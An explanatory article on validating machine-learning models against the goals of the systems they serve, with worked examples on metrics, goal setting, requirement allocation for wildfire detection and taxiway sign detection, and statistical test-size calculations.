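# Validating learned models against the goals of the larger system they serve

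## What it means to validate a model that is part of a larger system

A learned model is a function that software fits to data, instead of rules that a programmer writes. Examples include an image classifier that labels a scan as cancerous or benign and a large language model that produces text in reply to text. A model is usually part of a larger system, such as a car, a hospital's reporting software or a travel website, and it works with other programs, machines and people to produce the result people want. In engineering, validating the model means finding out whether it helps that larger system serve its purpose.

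Developers usually test a model by running it on stored examples with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This score is an offline metric, meaning that the model's outputs are not used for anything during the test. A system can do its job badly even when its model has a good offline score, and people in safety engineering, software engineering, medicine and online business have all written about why. They use different vocabularies, and the word "validation" causes the most confusion.

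### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, a validation set is the portion of the data used to choose between models. A developer splits the collected examples into three parts, fits several candidate models to the training set, compares them on the validation set, and measures the best one on the test set, ideally only once. The final measurement needs fresh data because choosing a model is a kind of fitting. Someone who compares a hundred candidates on the same thousand examples will tend to pick one that suits those examples partly by luck. Kästner (2025) therefore counts the validation set as part of training in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around learned models. *From X-Rays to AI* gives the US medical device term for the same portion, "tuning data", which is less confusing.

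A good test-set score is evidence that the model will do well on more examples like those the developer collected, but not that users will supply such examples or benefit from correct answers.

Engineers use "validation" for those further questions and distinguish it from "verification". NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, with typical users and under realistic or simulated conditions. Kästner gives the example of a programmer who writes a function that returns the day after a given date in the Gregorian calendar, as the specification demands. The function passes every test, but the customer needed the Hebrew calendar. The function therefore passes verification but fails validation, and more tests against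 the same specification would not have exposed the problem.

Requirements need validating too. In a presentation to systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) ask whether the requirements properly represent the customer's need, and then whether the finished product satisfies that need when representative operators run it. A mismatch with the customer's need is cheaper to discover in the first check.

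Learned models fit awkwardly into this scheme, because verification needs a specification and nobody can write one for "detect whether there is cancer in this image". If someone could write the rules, there would be no reason to learn them from data. A cancer classifier is expected to be wrong sometimes, so a single wrong output isn't a bug, as it would be in the date function. Kästner concludes that judging a model means validating it, or checking whether it fits the need well enough. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) instead use the word "verification" in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS, their method for assembling a safety argument, has a "model verification" stage in which developers test the model against its safety requirements on inputs absent from the training data.

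The two usages conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a team requires a road-sign detector to find 99 of every 100 stop signs at fifty metres in daylight. Checking that the detector meets this requirement is verification in NASA's sense, even though a detector that passes will still miss some signs. Validation means checking whether that detection rate at fifty metres is enough to keep the car from entering junctions at speed, which the team cannot determine by counting detected signs.

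### Model, component and system

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine-learning component as a trained model together with a module that processes its data. Here, the component also includes the code that handles the model's outputs. If the code that resizes camera images has a fault, for example, the component will give wrong answers even though the model is as good as it was when tested. The component is part of the system, which is everything that jointly produces the outcome, including hardware, procedures and people.

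Carnegie Mellon University's *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, describes two products in which models play different roles. The first is tax software that consists mostly of ordinary code. The vendor adds a model that estimates a customer's risk of an audit, and the program then offers the customer audit insurance. The second is a transcription service that uses a speech recogniser to turn uploaded recordings into text. The company sells the model's output, but it also needs a website, storage, a payment service and a way to notice when files get stuck.

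Suppose each model is right 95 times in 100. An audit estimate that is wrong for one customer in twenty will lead some people to buy insurance they did not need and others to go without insurance they needed. Their tax returns are unaffected, and according to the chapter, a rough estimate is probably enough for many users. A recogniser that gets one word in twenty wrong will put about 300 errors into the transcript of a forty-minute interview at 150 words a minute, and the person who paid for the transcript has to find them.

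Even that comparison is too simple, because it also matters which words are wrong and what the customer can do about them. In Kästner's imagined start-up, one customer complains that the service transcribed medical diagnoses wrongly and with high confidence. Customers' recordings are also noisier than the academic benchmarks on which the founders' models did so well. But if the model supplies a confidence score for each word, the website can highlight the doubtful words for correction, and a recogniser that is 95 per cent accurate may then be good enough for an interviewer. The same recogniser could be useless for live captions, because nobody has time to correct them.

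### Counting a model's errors

A single percentage doesn't show which mistakes a yes-or-no model makes. The model can raise a false alarm (a false positive), such as reporting cancer in a healthy person, or miss a real case (a false negative). Kästner gives the example of a screening programme in which about one person in 2,000 has cancer. The table applies that rate to 200,000 people. The other counts are invented, but they give the same precision as Kästner's example.

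| | Has cancer | Does not have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports cancer | 90 (true positives) | 8,910 (false positives) |
| Model reports no cancer | 10 (false negatives) | 190,990 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (90 + 190,990) / 200,000, or about 95.5 per cent. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, 90 out of 100, or 0.9. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, 90 out of 9,000, or 0.01. A program that reported "no cancer" for everybody would have a higher accuracy than the model, 99.95 per cent, but it would be worthless because its recall would be zero.

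Many classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a "yes". A lower threshold typically catches more of the real cases but also raises more false alarms, so recall goes up and precision goes down.

Whether the model in the table is any good depends on what happens to the 9,000 people it flags. If a radiologist takes a second look at each flagged scan, finding 90 of the 100 cancers may well be worth the extra work. If another clinic has the same counts but sends every flagged person straight to a biopsy, 8,910 healthy people have a biopsy in order to find those 90 cancers.

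### From the model to the product

Critics have complained since at least 1992 that researchers stop at a model's score. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) quotes a journal editor's complaint from that year and reports that 148 of 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning included experiments. Of those 148, 34 used only synthetic data or the standard public data sets of the University of California, Irvine, and only one of the 148 interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from.

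Wagstaff objects to abstract metrics because they have the same range in every field but not the same meaning. An accuracy of 80 per cent might be enough for telling iris species apart, but hardly enough for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Wagstaff asks researchers to report effects such as money or lives saved, or at least to explain how a gain in accuracy affects the original problem.

Practitioners meanwhile had the opposite worry, that models already in use were expensive to maintain. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that later results from doing work quickly now. The paper estimated that a mature system might consist of at most 5 per cent machine-learning code, with the rest moving data into and out of that code.

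They also pointed out that improving one model can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose three models vote on ten questions. Each gets three wrong, but no two fail on the same question, so the majority is always right. The third model is then replaced with one that gets only two wrong, but it shares one of those errors with the first model and the other with the second. A developer who tested the new model alone would see accuracy rise from 70 to 80 per cent and approve it, even though the majority now gets eight questions right instead of ten.

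Work of this kind drew attention to the pipeline, which covers collecting data, training a model, releasing it and monitoring it. Tools for automating these steps are called MLOps. Carnegie Mellon University's chapter argues that this wider view is still centred on the model, because the pipeline starts from requirements on the model and ends with a working service, and the people working on it don't need to ask where the requirements came from. The chapter focuses instead on the product, its users and its surroundings. Its evidence includes the hotel site Booking.com, where more accurate models did not reliably sell more rooms.

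### What a score on the model alone can settle

Paterson and colleagues hold that a safety claim about a model makes sense only relative to the system, the model's role in it, the environment and the hazards present. Their sign detector, for example, may confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign. In a self-driving car that error could kill someone, whereas in software that compiles an inventory of road signs, a clerk would have to correct an entry. Carnegie Mellon's chapter uses an example from the engineer Geoff Hulten, a toaster in which a model sets the toasting time. The model will occasionally set a time that is far too long. A thermal fuse that cuts the power prevents this from causing a kitchen fire, but studying the model alone would not reveal whether the toaster has one.

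*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) extends the claim to language models that anyone can use for any purpose. Its main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write such messages would have to refuse to write emails. The argument depends on the model lacking context. A model that can open the link can judge the email better, though an attacker can always withhold the link. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their claim is mainly about misuse, applies less strongly to other failures, and has exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They still see some use in testing models.

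Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Cullen's point is about where to intervene. One can accept it and still hold that only the setting determines whether the intervention was enough.

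The reasons for scoring models on their own are mostly practical. Carnegie Mellon University's *Quality Assurance Basics*, another chapter of the textbook, notes that tests of small units are the easiest to automate, while automated tests of a whole system through its user interface tend to be tedious and brittle, so many organisations test systems by hand or on live users. Testing a cancer classifier on live users would mean testing it on patients, and Kästner recommends rigorous offline evaluation before any patient depends on the model. Separate scores also help engineers locate faults, such as whether a car ran a stop sign because the detector missed it or because the brakes failed.

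Comparability is a weaker argument than it looks. Wagstaff agrees that shared data sets should let researchers compare methods directly, but says the comparisons fail in practice because experiments differ in how they split the data and what they measure. This is a problem of sloppy practice, which a team avoids by testing two candidates in the same way on the same data.

A model's scores are necessary for validation, but someone has to set the minimum acceptable score based on the system and its purpose. The same model can therefore be good enough for one system and not for another. Kästner suggests that 99 per cent accuracy might be terrible for avoiding collisions between aircraft, while 10 per cent could be good enough in drug discovery, where chemists will accept many false leads to find a real one.

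The line between model and system is not always easy to draw. Paterson and colleagues describe a car in which separate components clean up camera images, detect objects, track them in a database, and control the brakes and steering. An end-to-end driving model replaces most of these components with a single learned function from images to steering and braking. The model is then nearly all of the software, so testing it comes close to testing the system, although the tyres, the road and the other drivers remain outside it. However, engineers can no longer score the detector separately. If the car runs a stop sign, there may be no intermediate output to show whether it failed to detect the sign or failed to respond to it.

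## Writing down the system's goals so that they can be measured

A team has to state what the system should achieve before it can say how good a model must be. If it starts from a model metric, it can easily treat the metric as the goal. Google's *Measuring success*, a guide for planning machine-learning projects, gives an invented example in which a company builds a model to predict which customers are about to leave, so that it can give them a reason to stay. The model reaches "95% prediction quality", but when the company tries it on a small sample of users, revenue does not rise and more customers leave than before. One possible explanation is that the model identifies departing customers only in their last seven days, too late for an offer to change their minds. If the team had started from the goal of keeping more customers, someone might have asked how early an offer must arrive to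 work.

### Four layers of goals

*Setting and Measuring Goals*, a chapter of Kästner's *Machine Learning in Production*, separates the goals of the organisation, the product, its users and the model. Its example is a company that sells marketing services to lawyers and plans a chatbot for their websites. Visitors can ask the bot about divorce forms or child custody rules. It answers some questions itself, and otherwise takes the visitor's details and arranges a meeting with the lawyer.

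The organisation wants profit, and in the short run it can measure progress by counting the lawyers who pay for a licence. The product should make the lawyers' websites modern and helpful and connect the lawyers with potential clients. Its users are lawyers who want clients and visitors who want legal advice. The model's goal is to understand questions and answer them sensibly, and developers can score how well it does this on stored conversations.

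The company hopes that a better model will lead to better conversations, more clients for the lawyers and more renewed licences. But a model that answers legal questions better can also answer some that would otherwise have sent the visitor to a lawyer. Suppose that 1,000 people use the bot each month, that it fully answers 300 of them, and that one in ten of the other 700 hires the lawyer, which makes 70 new clients. If a better model fully answers 600 people, one in ten of the remaining 400 makes 40 new clients. The model's scores have gone up and the visitors are happier, but the lawyers, who pay for the bot, gain 30 fewer clients a month. With the better model, the bot would need 1,750 visitors a month to bring in 70 clients again.

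Kästner concludes that a basic model may be satisfactory here, and that its failures on hard questions may even be intentional, since they lead visitors to a lawyer. That is right if the lawyers' business is what counts, but a visitor who paid for an hour of a lawyer's time and could have filled in the form alone has reason to disagree. Writing down all four layers does not decide whose interests matter more, but it keeps the data scientists from deciding this by accident when they pick the most accurate model.

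### From a goal to a number

To make a goal measurable, Kästner asks for a measure, a description of the data to collect, and a rule for calculating the measure from the data. To measure the satisfaction of subscribing lawyers, for example, the company might email a survey to a random 5 per cent of them each month, ask for one to five stars, and average the ratings. The description should be precise enough for a developer to defend the result in front of a judge after someone else has repeated the measurement. The example falls short of that standard because it doesn't say how to treat lawyers who ignore the email, and it misses those who cancelled in annoyance because only current subscribers are surveyed.

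Repeating the survey would not reveal the second gap. Random noise tends to average out over many observations, but a systematic error remains. In Kästner's example, a company that counts expired subscriptions in its revenue gets a repeatable figure that is always too high. It may notice the error only when the figure disagrees with another record.

Even with a sound measurement, someone still has to decide what result is good enough. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, treats what to evaluate, how to measure it and what is acceptable as three distinct decisions that people often conflate. An average of 4.1 stars can be judged a success or failure only after someone has chosen a minimum, and an accident rate only after someone has chosen a maximum.

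Goal-Question-Metric, a widely used procedure for deriving metrics from goals, came out of flight software development at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The team writes down a goal, then the questions whose answers would show whether it has reached the goal, and only then the metrics that answer those questions. The goal has a fixed form, which *GQM+Strategies* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007) divides into the object of study, purpose, focus, viewpoint and context.

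The same group works through an example in *Linking Software Development and Business Strategy Through Measurement* (2010). ABC, an invented company, sells access to information on the web, and its managers want profit to grow by 10 per cent a year. In the fixed form, the goal is to analyse the trend in profit (object) in order to evaluate it (purpose) against a 10 per cent annual increase (focus), from the managers' viewpoint and in the context of ABC. The questions are what the profit is now and what it is in each later year. The metrics are amounts of money, and the rule for interpreting them is that each year's profit must be at least 1.1 times the previous year's. If ABC makes a profit of $2 million in one year, it must make at least $2.2 million in the next to meet the goal, so $2.15 million would be a failure.

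The method becomes more useful one level down, where ABC has to say how it will increase profit. The company decides to add features, and it records the assumption that more features will make customers more satisfied and lead them to use the service more. The software department's goal is then to produce a release every six months with at least 5 per cent more functionality than the last. Because ABC measures both goals, it can learn from cases where only one is met. If profit grows by 10 per cent although the releases fell short, Basili and colleagues conclude that the assumptions were wrong, perhaps because one particular feature brought in all the extra business. If the releases arrive as planned and profit stays flat, the assumption is again the first thing to doubt.

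A model's accuracy belongs at the bottom of such a chain, in the same position as ABC's 5 per cent. The chatbot company would write down its assumption that better answers bring the lawyers more clients, and could later test it by experiment.

### The world and the machine

ABC's assumption is about what customers like. Software that senses or controls physical things also depends on assumptions about its surroundings, and the software engineer Michael Jackson worked out how these fit into the argument. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, meaning the programmed computer, from the environment in which the customer wants something to happen. A requirement R is a statement about the environment, such as "when someone presses the button, the lift comes to that floor". A specification S covers only what the machine and the environment share, such as a sensor's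 signal or the switch that starts the motor. Assertions E describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The developer then has to show that

E, S ⊢ R

or in words, that R follows from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment.

In Jackson's lift, the sensor at each floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor. The machine switches off the motor at this signal, and the car rises another 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch below the floor. That 8-inch rise is a property of the motor and the car and isn't in the machine's instructions, but the passengers depend on it as much as on the software.

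Kästner's chapter *Requirements* illustrates a false assumption with Lufthansa Flight 2904, which crashed on landing at Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow a plane on the runway. They must never open in the air, but the pilots must be able to open them on the ground. Software cannot directly detect whether a plane is on the ground. On this Airbus A320, it allowed the reversers to open only when the plane's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, on the assumption that a plane on the ground rests on both.

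The crew had banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down nine seconds before the left. When the pilots selected full reverse, the right and nose wheels were on the runway. The reversers stayed locked for another five seconds while the plane travelled about 400 metres. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died. The crew's decisions were the main cause, because they landed too fast and with a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit. But the software met its specification and still prevented a plane on the ground from using its reversers.

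A learned model's training data add further assumptions. Kästner describes a smartwatch that detects falls from its motion and calls for help. If the developers recorded falls only in one network of senior homes, they assume that falls elsewhere produce similar motion, which may not be true of a fall onto a plush carpet at home. Since the model will miss some falls, S can specify only a detection rate, and R has to allow for the misses.

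The product may also make the assumptions in E false. Jackson points out that E has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running. Wearers who have had several false alarms may take the watch off before gardening, and it can't detect a fall if they aren't wearing it.

### Asking the people affected

Engineers are unlikely to think of all this by themselves. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for finding out what matters to the people who will use a system, answer for it or live with its consequences. A team first collects concerns through interviews, workshops and documents. It then groups them and defines each as a "construct", a named, observable property. Finally, it describes how the system might bring about the outcome in question and what evidence would reveal it. The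 team records the results in a Context Brief, along with the decisions ahead and the open uncertainties.

In the example, a publicly owned rail operator wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job in its control rooms. One concern is that employees will rely on the tool too much and lose their skills, which the team calls "over-reliance". Recruiters have many applications and little time, so they may accept whoever the software ranks at the top. The team can therefore measure how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the software's summary before the application. A test on stored applications could not supply these figures, because they depend on what recruiters do at work.

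Context specification starts from people's worries, whereas ABC started from its managers' target. It also stops at an earlier stage. The rail example doesn't specify what rate of overrides would be too low, and Holmes and colleagues say that the constructs and indicators are not yet final metrics.

There is no evidence so far that the procedure leads to better evaluations or decisions. The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real deployments to future work. They also expect trouble in organisations that have incomplete internal documents or lack people with the skills to run the interviews. The argument for asking people is plausible, but nobody has compared the results with what an experienced manager would write down in an afternoon.

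The example also shows how easily a group can be left out. Holmes and colleagues count applicants among the people affected, but the interviews in the example are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the sample Context Brief does not list applicants as stakeholders. An applicant might well ask who checks a low ranking, while a busy recruiter has less reason to ask. Kästner describes a similar omission with the watch, which could please its elderly buyers but annoy emergency responders with badly designed notifications. Kästner's remedy is to list everyone with an interest in the product early on, including people who will never buy or use it.

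Even the people the team asks may change their minds. They may want the watch to call for help automatically until it mistakes a wave of the hand for a fall. Developers can find this out before training a model by running a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a person watches the test user on video and does the model's job.

### Unstated goals and convenient measures

Sometimes a team has plenty of data but no stated goal to compare it with. *Litmus* (2026) proposes questioning the people who build a system before designing its metrics, for instance by asking whether they expect a fallback to run often or rarely. The legal chatbot's fallback is to pass the visitor to a lawyer. The company can count these handovers in its logs, but it can't judge whether a rise is good without knowing if the bot is meant to answer questions or find clients.

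The same logs contain the number of messages that each visitor sends, but this number is an unreliable measure of satisfaction. A visitor may send twenty messages because the bot is helpful or because it keeps misunderstanding the question. Kästner uses the term "streetlight effect" for the temptation to choose a measure because it is easy to collect, after the drunkard who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

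A measure that is a poor substitute for a goal becomes a worse one when people are rewarded for improving it. For example, developers whose pay depends on the number of bugs they fix can introduce bugs in order to fix them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Kästner advises against using measures as incentives, but this is hard to follow with a learned model because training consists of optimising a measure.

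### Goals that conflict

Some goals conflict no matter how well a team states them. *Contextualising and Aligning Security Metrics and Business Objectives* (2019) gives the example of confidential data, which an organisation may be able to protect only by making it less available to the people who need it.

One way to handle a conflict between goals is to pursue one and set a limit on the other. Google recommends this for model metrics. For example, a fraud detector might catch as many frauds as possible while keeping its precision above a fixed value. Similarly, the chatbot company could answer as many questions as it can provided that the lawyers still gain at least 70 clients a month, though someone would still have to choose that minimum.

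The law occasionally decides such questions. Otherwise, Kästner observes, somebody usually has the power to make the final decision, often the person who pays for the development. This is surely an accurate description of what happens, but it is less attractive as a rule when other people bear the consequences, as the rail applicants would. Holmes and colleagues want the process to involve people who could lose out from the choice of criteria, but they give no rule for deciding between people who disagree.

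Kästner recommends recording the final requirement together with the reasons for the trade-off, whoever makes the decision. The goal template of Basili and colleagues also has a line for competing goals. For the watch, the team might record that the device calls for help 30 seconds after detecting a fall unless the wearer presses "I'm fine", that the team rejected an immediate call because of false alarms, and that an unconscious wearer will therefore wait an extra 30 seconds. The team should also record who accepted that delay. If it later finds that embarrassed wearers press the button even when they need help, it will know which decision to reopen and whom to ask.

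## Turning a system requirement into a requirement on the model

"The watch summons help when its wearer falls" is a requirement on a whole system. The people who build the model need a narrower requirement that they can test, such as a maximum share of falls that the model may miss. Engineers derive it by allocation, which means dividing the system requirement among the parts that must jointly meet it. They decide which parts affect the outcome and how much failure each may contribute. For a learned model, they also have to express its share of the requirement as a score they can compute from stored data.

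### Which part is responsible for what

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned service that would use eight small satellites to look for wildfires in Oregon. A neural network on board each satellite marks the pixels that contain fire, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground for the fire service. The satellite sends text instead of images because it can transmit thirty alerts in 0.12 seconds, while thirty images would take a whole eight-minute pass over the ground station.

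The service could miss a fire, or it could send firefighters to a fire that does not exist while a real one burns elsewhere. The engineers wrote four requirements on the service to control these two hazards, and used three of the four to derive requirements on the model.

| Requirement on the alert service | Requirement on the model |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 metres of its true position | Mark only points less than 6 pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
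| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures | Identify 95% of the fires that meet a standard threshold for satellite images |
| Raise no more false alerts than the existing service, about 52 a month | Raise no more than 52 false alerts a month |

Hawkins and colleagues apply the three-hour limit to the satellites and communication links. The delay depends mostly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how long the alert takes to reach the emergency services, which a better neural network would not change.

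The model still has some effect on the delay. Its requirements exclude night-time images and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres, but the three hours are counted from when the fire starts. If a fire starts at nine in the evening, nothing requires the model to detect it before morning, however often the satellites pass. Someone therefore has to compare the conditions attached to the model's requirements with all four requirements on the service, including the one assumed not to concern the model.

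The other numbers pass from the service to the model almost unchanged, which leaves little allowance for failures elsewhere. The six pixels account for 180 of the 200 metres, so an error of more than 20 metres in working out where the camera was pointing could break the requirement. The 95 per cent leaves no allowance. If the model finds exactly 95 per cent of the fires and the radio link loses one alert in a hundred, the service reports about 94 per cent and fails its requirement, even though the model meets its own.

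The limit of 52 false alerts has a different problem, because Hawkins and colleagues apply a national figure to Oregon. The figure comes from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire alert service, which detects about 5,000 wildfires in the United States in an average month, around 52 of them false. If Oregon had 250 of the 5,000 fires (an invented number), 52 false alerts would mean about one for every five real fires, compared with about one in a hundred for FIRMS. A limit on the share of alerts that are false would have meant the same thing in Oregon as it does nationally.

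The unit of time is also a problem. In simulated satellite passes over Oregon, the strictest of three ways of judging doubtful pixels gave 96 false alerts and the middle one gave 27. Hawkins and colleagues compare these counts with the limit of 52 and call the strict result a marginal failure. But the limit is for a month of operation, so the comparison means little unless we know how much of a month the simulated passes represent.

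Test results can also shift a responsibility from the model back to the system. A separate team collected images for the model's final check. The model failed on every image of an urban area because it detected many fires that did not exist. The engineers concluded that the safety case should list urban areas as a limitation on the model's use. This relaxes the requirement on the model, but the service still has to find 95 per cent of the fires in its area. Either another part of the system must cover urban areas or the requirement on the service has to change.

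### From a hazard to a number

The wildfire engineers could copy their numbers from an existing service. Engineers without one have to start from how often they can tolerate the failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft warning system. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) had analysed an earlier version of that system.

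While an aircraft taxis, a camera films the ground ahead and a neural network checks each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. If the network finds a sign in enough images, the system warns the pilots. A failure to warn counts as "minor" on aviation's severity scale, because the pilots should be watching for the signs themselves and the system is only a backup. Regulators' guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours on average. The limit would presumably be stricter if the system had to brake the aircraft automatically.

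Engineers divide such an allowance using a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and the failures that could cause it below. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, its probability is approximately the sum of theirs, as long as they are small. The probabilities are multiplied instead if the failures must happen together and are independent. In Pai's tree, the warning can fail because the cockpit indication malfunctions, hardware breaks down or the sign detector gives the wrong answer. Any one of these is enough, so they share the same allowance.

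The average flight lasts four hours, so one failure in 1,000 hours equals 40 in 10,000 flights. The original analysis allotted a tenth of this, 4 in 10,000 flights, to missed signs. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, so the limit per sign is 2 in 10,000. Pai therefore requires the component's average probability of missing a sign to be below 0.0002 per taxi operation, which here means one encounter with a sign.

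Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware, which can break at random. They control software errors by prescribing how rigorously the developers must work. Like other software, a trained network doesn't fail at random, since the same image always produces the same answer. Pai justifies giving the network a failure probability by arguing that the images arrive at random. A network that is wrong about one in ten of the images the aircraft will meet has a failure probability of 0.1. This probability depends on the airports as well as the network, so it would change if the aircraft began to visit airports with dirtier signs.

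### From missed signs to missed images

The network processes one image at a time, so its developers need a limit on how often it can miss a sign in an image. The system has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, and at the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots the aircraft covers about 15 metres a second. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, during which the network processes 12 images.

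The software warns the pilots if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, meaning that a miss in one makes a miss in the next no more likely, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

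P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 7 to 12

For k = 7, the expression p⁷(1 − p)⁵ is the probability of one particular pattern of seven misses and five detections, and there are C(12, 7) = 792 such patterns. The other terms cover 8 to 12 misses in the same way.

With p = 0.2, the formula gives 39 missed signs in 10,000, far above the target of 2. The highest miss rate that meets the target is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives 0.5 missed signs in 10,000. The network must therefore have a recall of at least 0.9 on single images.

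The voting rule thus allows a network that misses one image in ten to serve a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. By the same formula, requiring seven detections would lower the tolerable miss rate from about 12 per cent to 8, and requiring five would raise it to 17. If a single detection in 12 images were enough, the network could miss 49 per cent of the images. But the formula ignores false warnings, which become more common as the rule requires fewer detections. Pai assumes that nothing at the airport resembles a No Entry sign, and accepts that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections.

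The choice of formula also matters. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution and settled on five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. With the binomial formula, those figures give about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the target.

Testers can't observe the network's true miss rate, only its miss rate on a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to work out how large the sample must be. If the measured rate is to lie within ε of the true rate, except with a probability of at most δ, the number of independent samples n must satisfy

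n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 gives ε = 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the inequality requires 26,393 images. If the network misses no more than 10 per cent of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2 per cent, which is under the 12.4 per cent limit. The sample must be large because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data. A normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would need only about 6,800 images.

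### Twelve images of the same sign

The weak point in the derivation is the assumption of independence. The camera takes all 12 images in just over a second, so mud that covers the sign in the first image will still cover it in the twelfth.

The following example is not Pai's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that aircraft encounter 10,000 signs and take 12 images of each. The paint on 100 of the signs has faded so much that the network misses them in all 1,200 of their images. It misses the other 9,900 signs in one image out of 11, at random, which adds 10,800 misses in 118,800 images. Altogether the network misses 12,000 of the 120,000 images, which is exactly 10 per cent, so it meets the requirement. But the pilots get no warning at any of the 100 faded signs, so the system misses 1 per cent of the signs, fifty times the target. Testing the network on more images would only confirm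 its 10 per cent miss rate.

The rate per image can also make a good system look bad. A network might miss every sign in the first six images, when the sign is far away, and find it in the last six. Its developers would reject it for missing the sign in half the images, yet the system would warn the pilots every time.

Pai concedes that consecutive images are not independent, but replies that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements. Testers must verify those requirements with realistic sequences of dependent images, and they may not use the binomial formula to infer how many signs the system misses. This reply succeeds because the original limit on missed signs remains one of the requirements, so the component in the example would fail even though its network meets the requirement on images. The reply also makes the derived value of 0.1 less important. Developers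 can aim for it while they train the network, but reaching it does not show that the system meets its target.

To show that, testers have to count whole encounters with signs. If the system missed 2 signs in 10,000, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.9998^15,000) of getting through 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. So about 15,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the target. If it misses one sign, testers need about 23,700 encounters. Taxiing past the same sign 15,000 times would not be enough, because those encounters are not independent.

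Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples, so the sample of 26,393 images seems to save less testing than it first did. If the images came from sequences of 12, they would show only about 2,200 signs. Testers could instead take one image from each encounter, but they would then need 26,393 encounters, which would be enough to test the limit on missed signs directly.

Changing the system may be easier than proving such a low miss rate. Pai notes that the example has a single chain of parts, any of which can prevent the warning, and that this puts the heaviest demands on each part. If a second detector can also trigger the warning, the pilots get no warning only when both detectors miss the sign. Each can then miss about 141 signs in 10,000, because 0.0141 × 0.0141 is about 0.0002. Showing that a detector is this good takes only about 210 encounters without a miss. However, the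 multiplication again assumes that the detectors fail independently. Two cameras may well miss the same faded sign, whereas a detector that compares the aircraft's position with an airport map does not depend on the paint.

### Several requirements in one score

Pai's derivation deals with a single kind of error. Paterson and colleagues set requirements for the stop-sign detector of a self-driving car, which can cause an accident by missing a sign, reporting one that isn't there or putting one in the wrong place. They start from the number of missed signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and consider how many signs the car will pass in that distance. The frame rate and the car's speed and brakes then affect how often, and how early, the detector must find each sign. They arrive at three requirements:

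- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1 per cent in each frame.
- The detector must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second requirement is looser than it sounds, because at 30 frames a second, 1 per cent allows 18 false detections a minute. Later components can filter out scattered false detections, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign is likely to produce several in a row.

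Paterson and colleagues then combine all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is a common score for object detectors. A detector attaches a confidence to each detection, and average precision summarises the trade-off between recall and precision at different confidence thresholds by averaging precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 1. The mean is then taken over the kinds of object. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

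A detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still break the first requirement. For example, a detector might find the sign in 90 per cent of frames and never raise a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as 0 beyond that, so its average precision is 0.90 and it passes. But it misses the sign in 10 per cent of frames, twice as many as the requirement allows.

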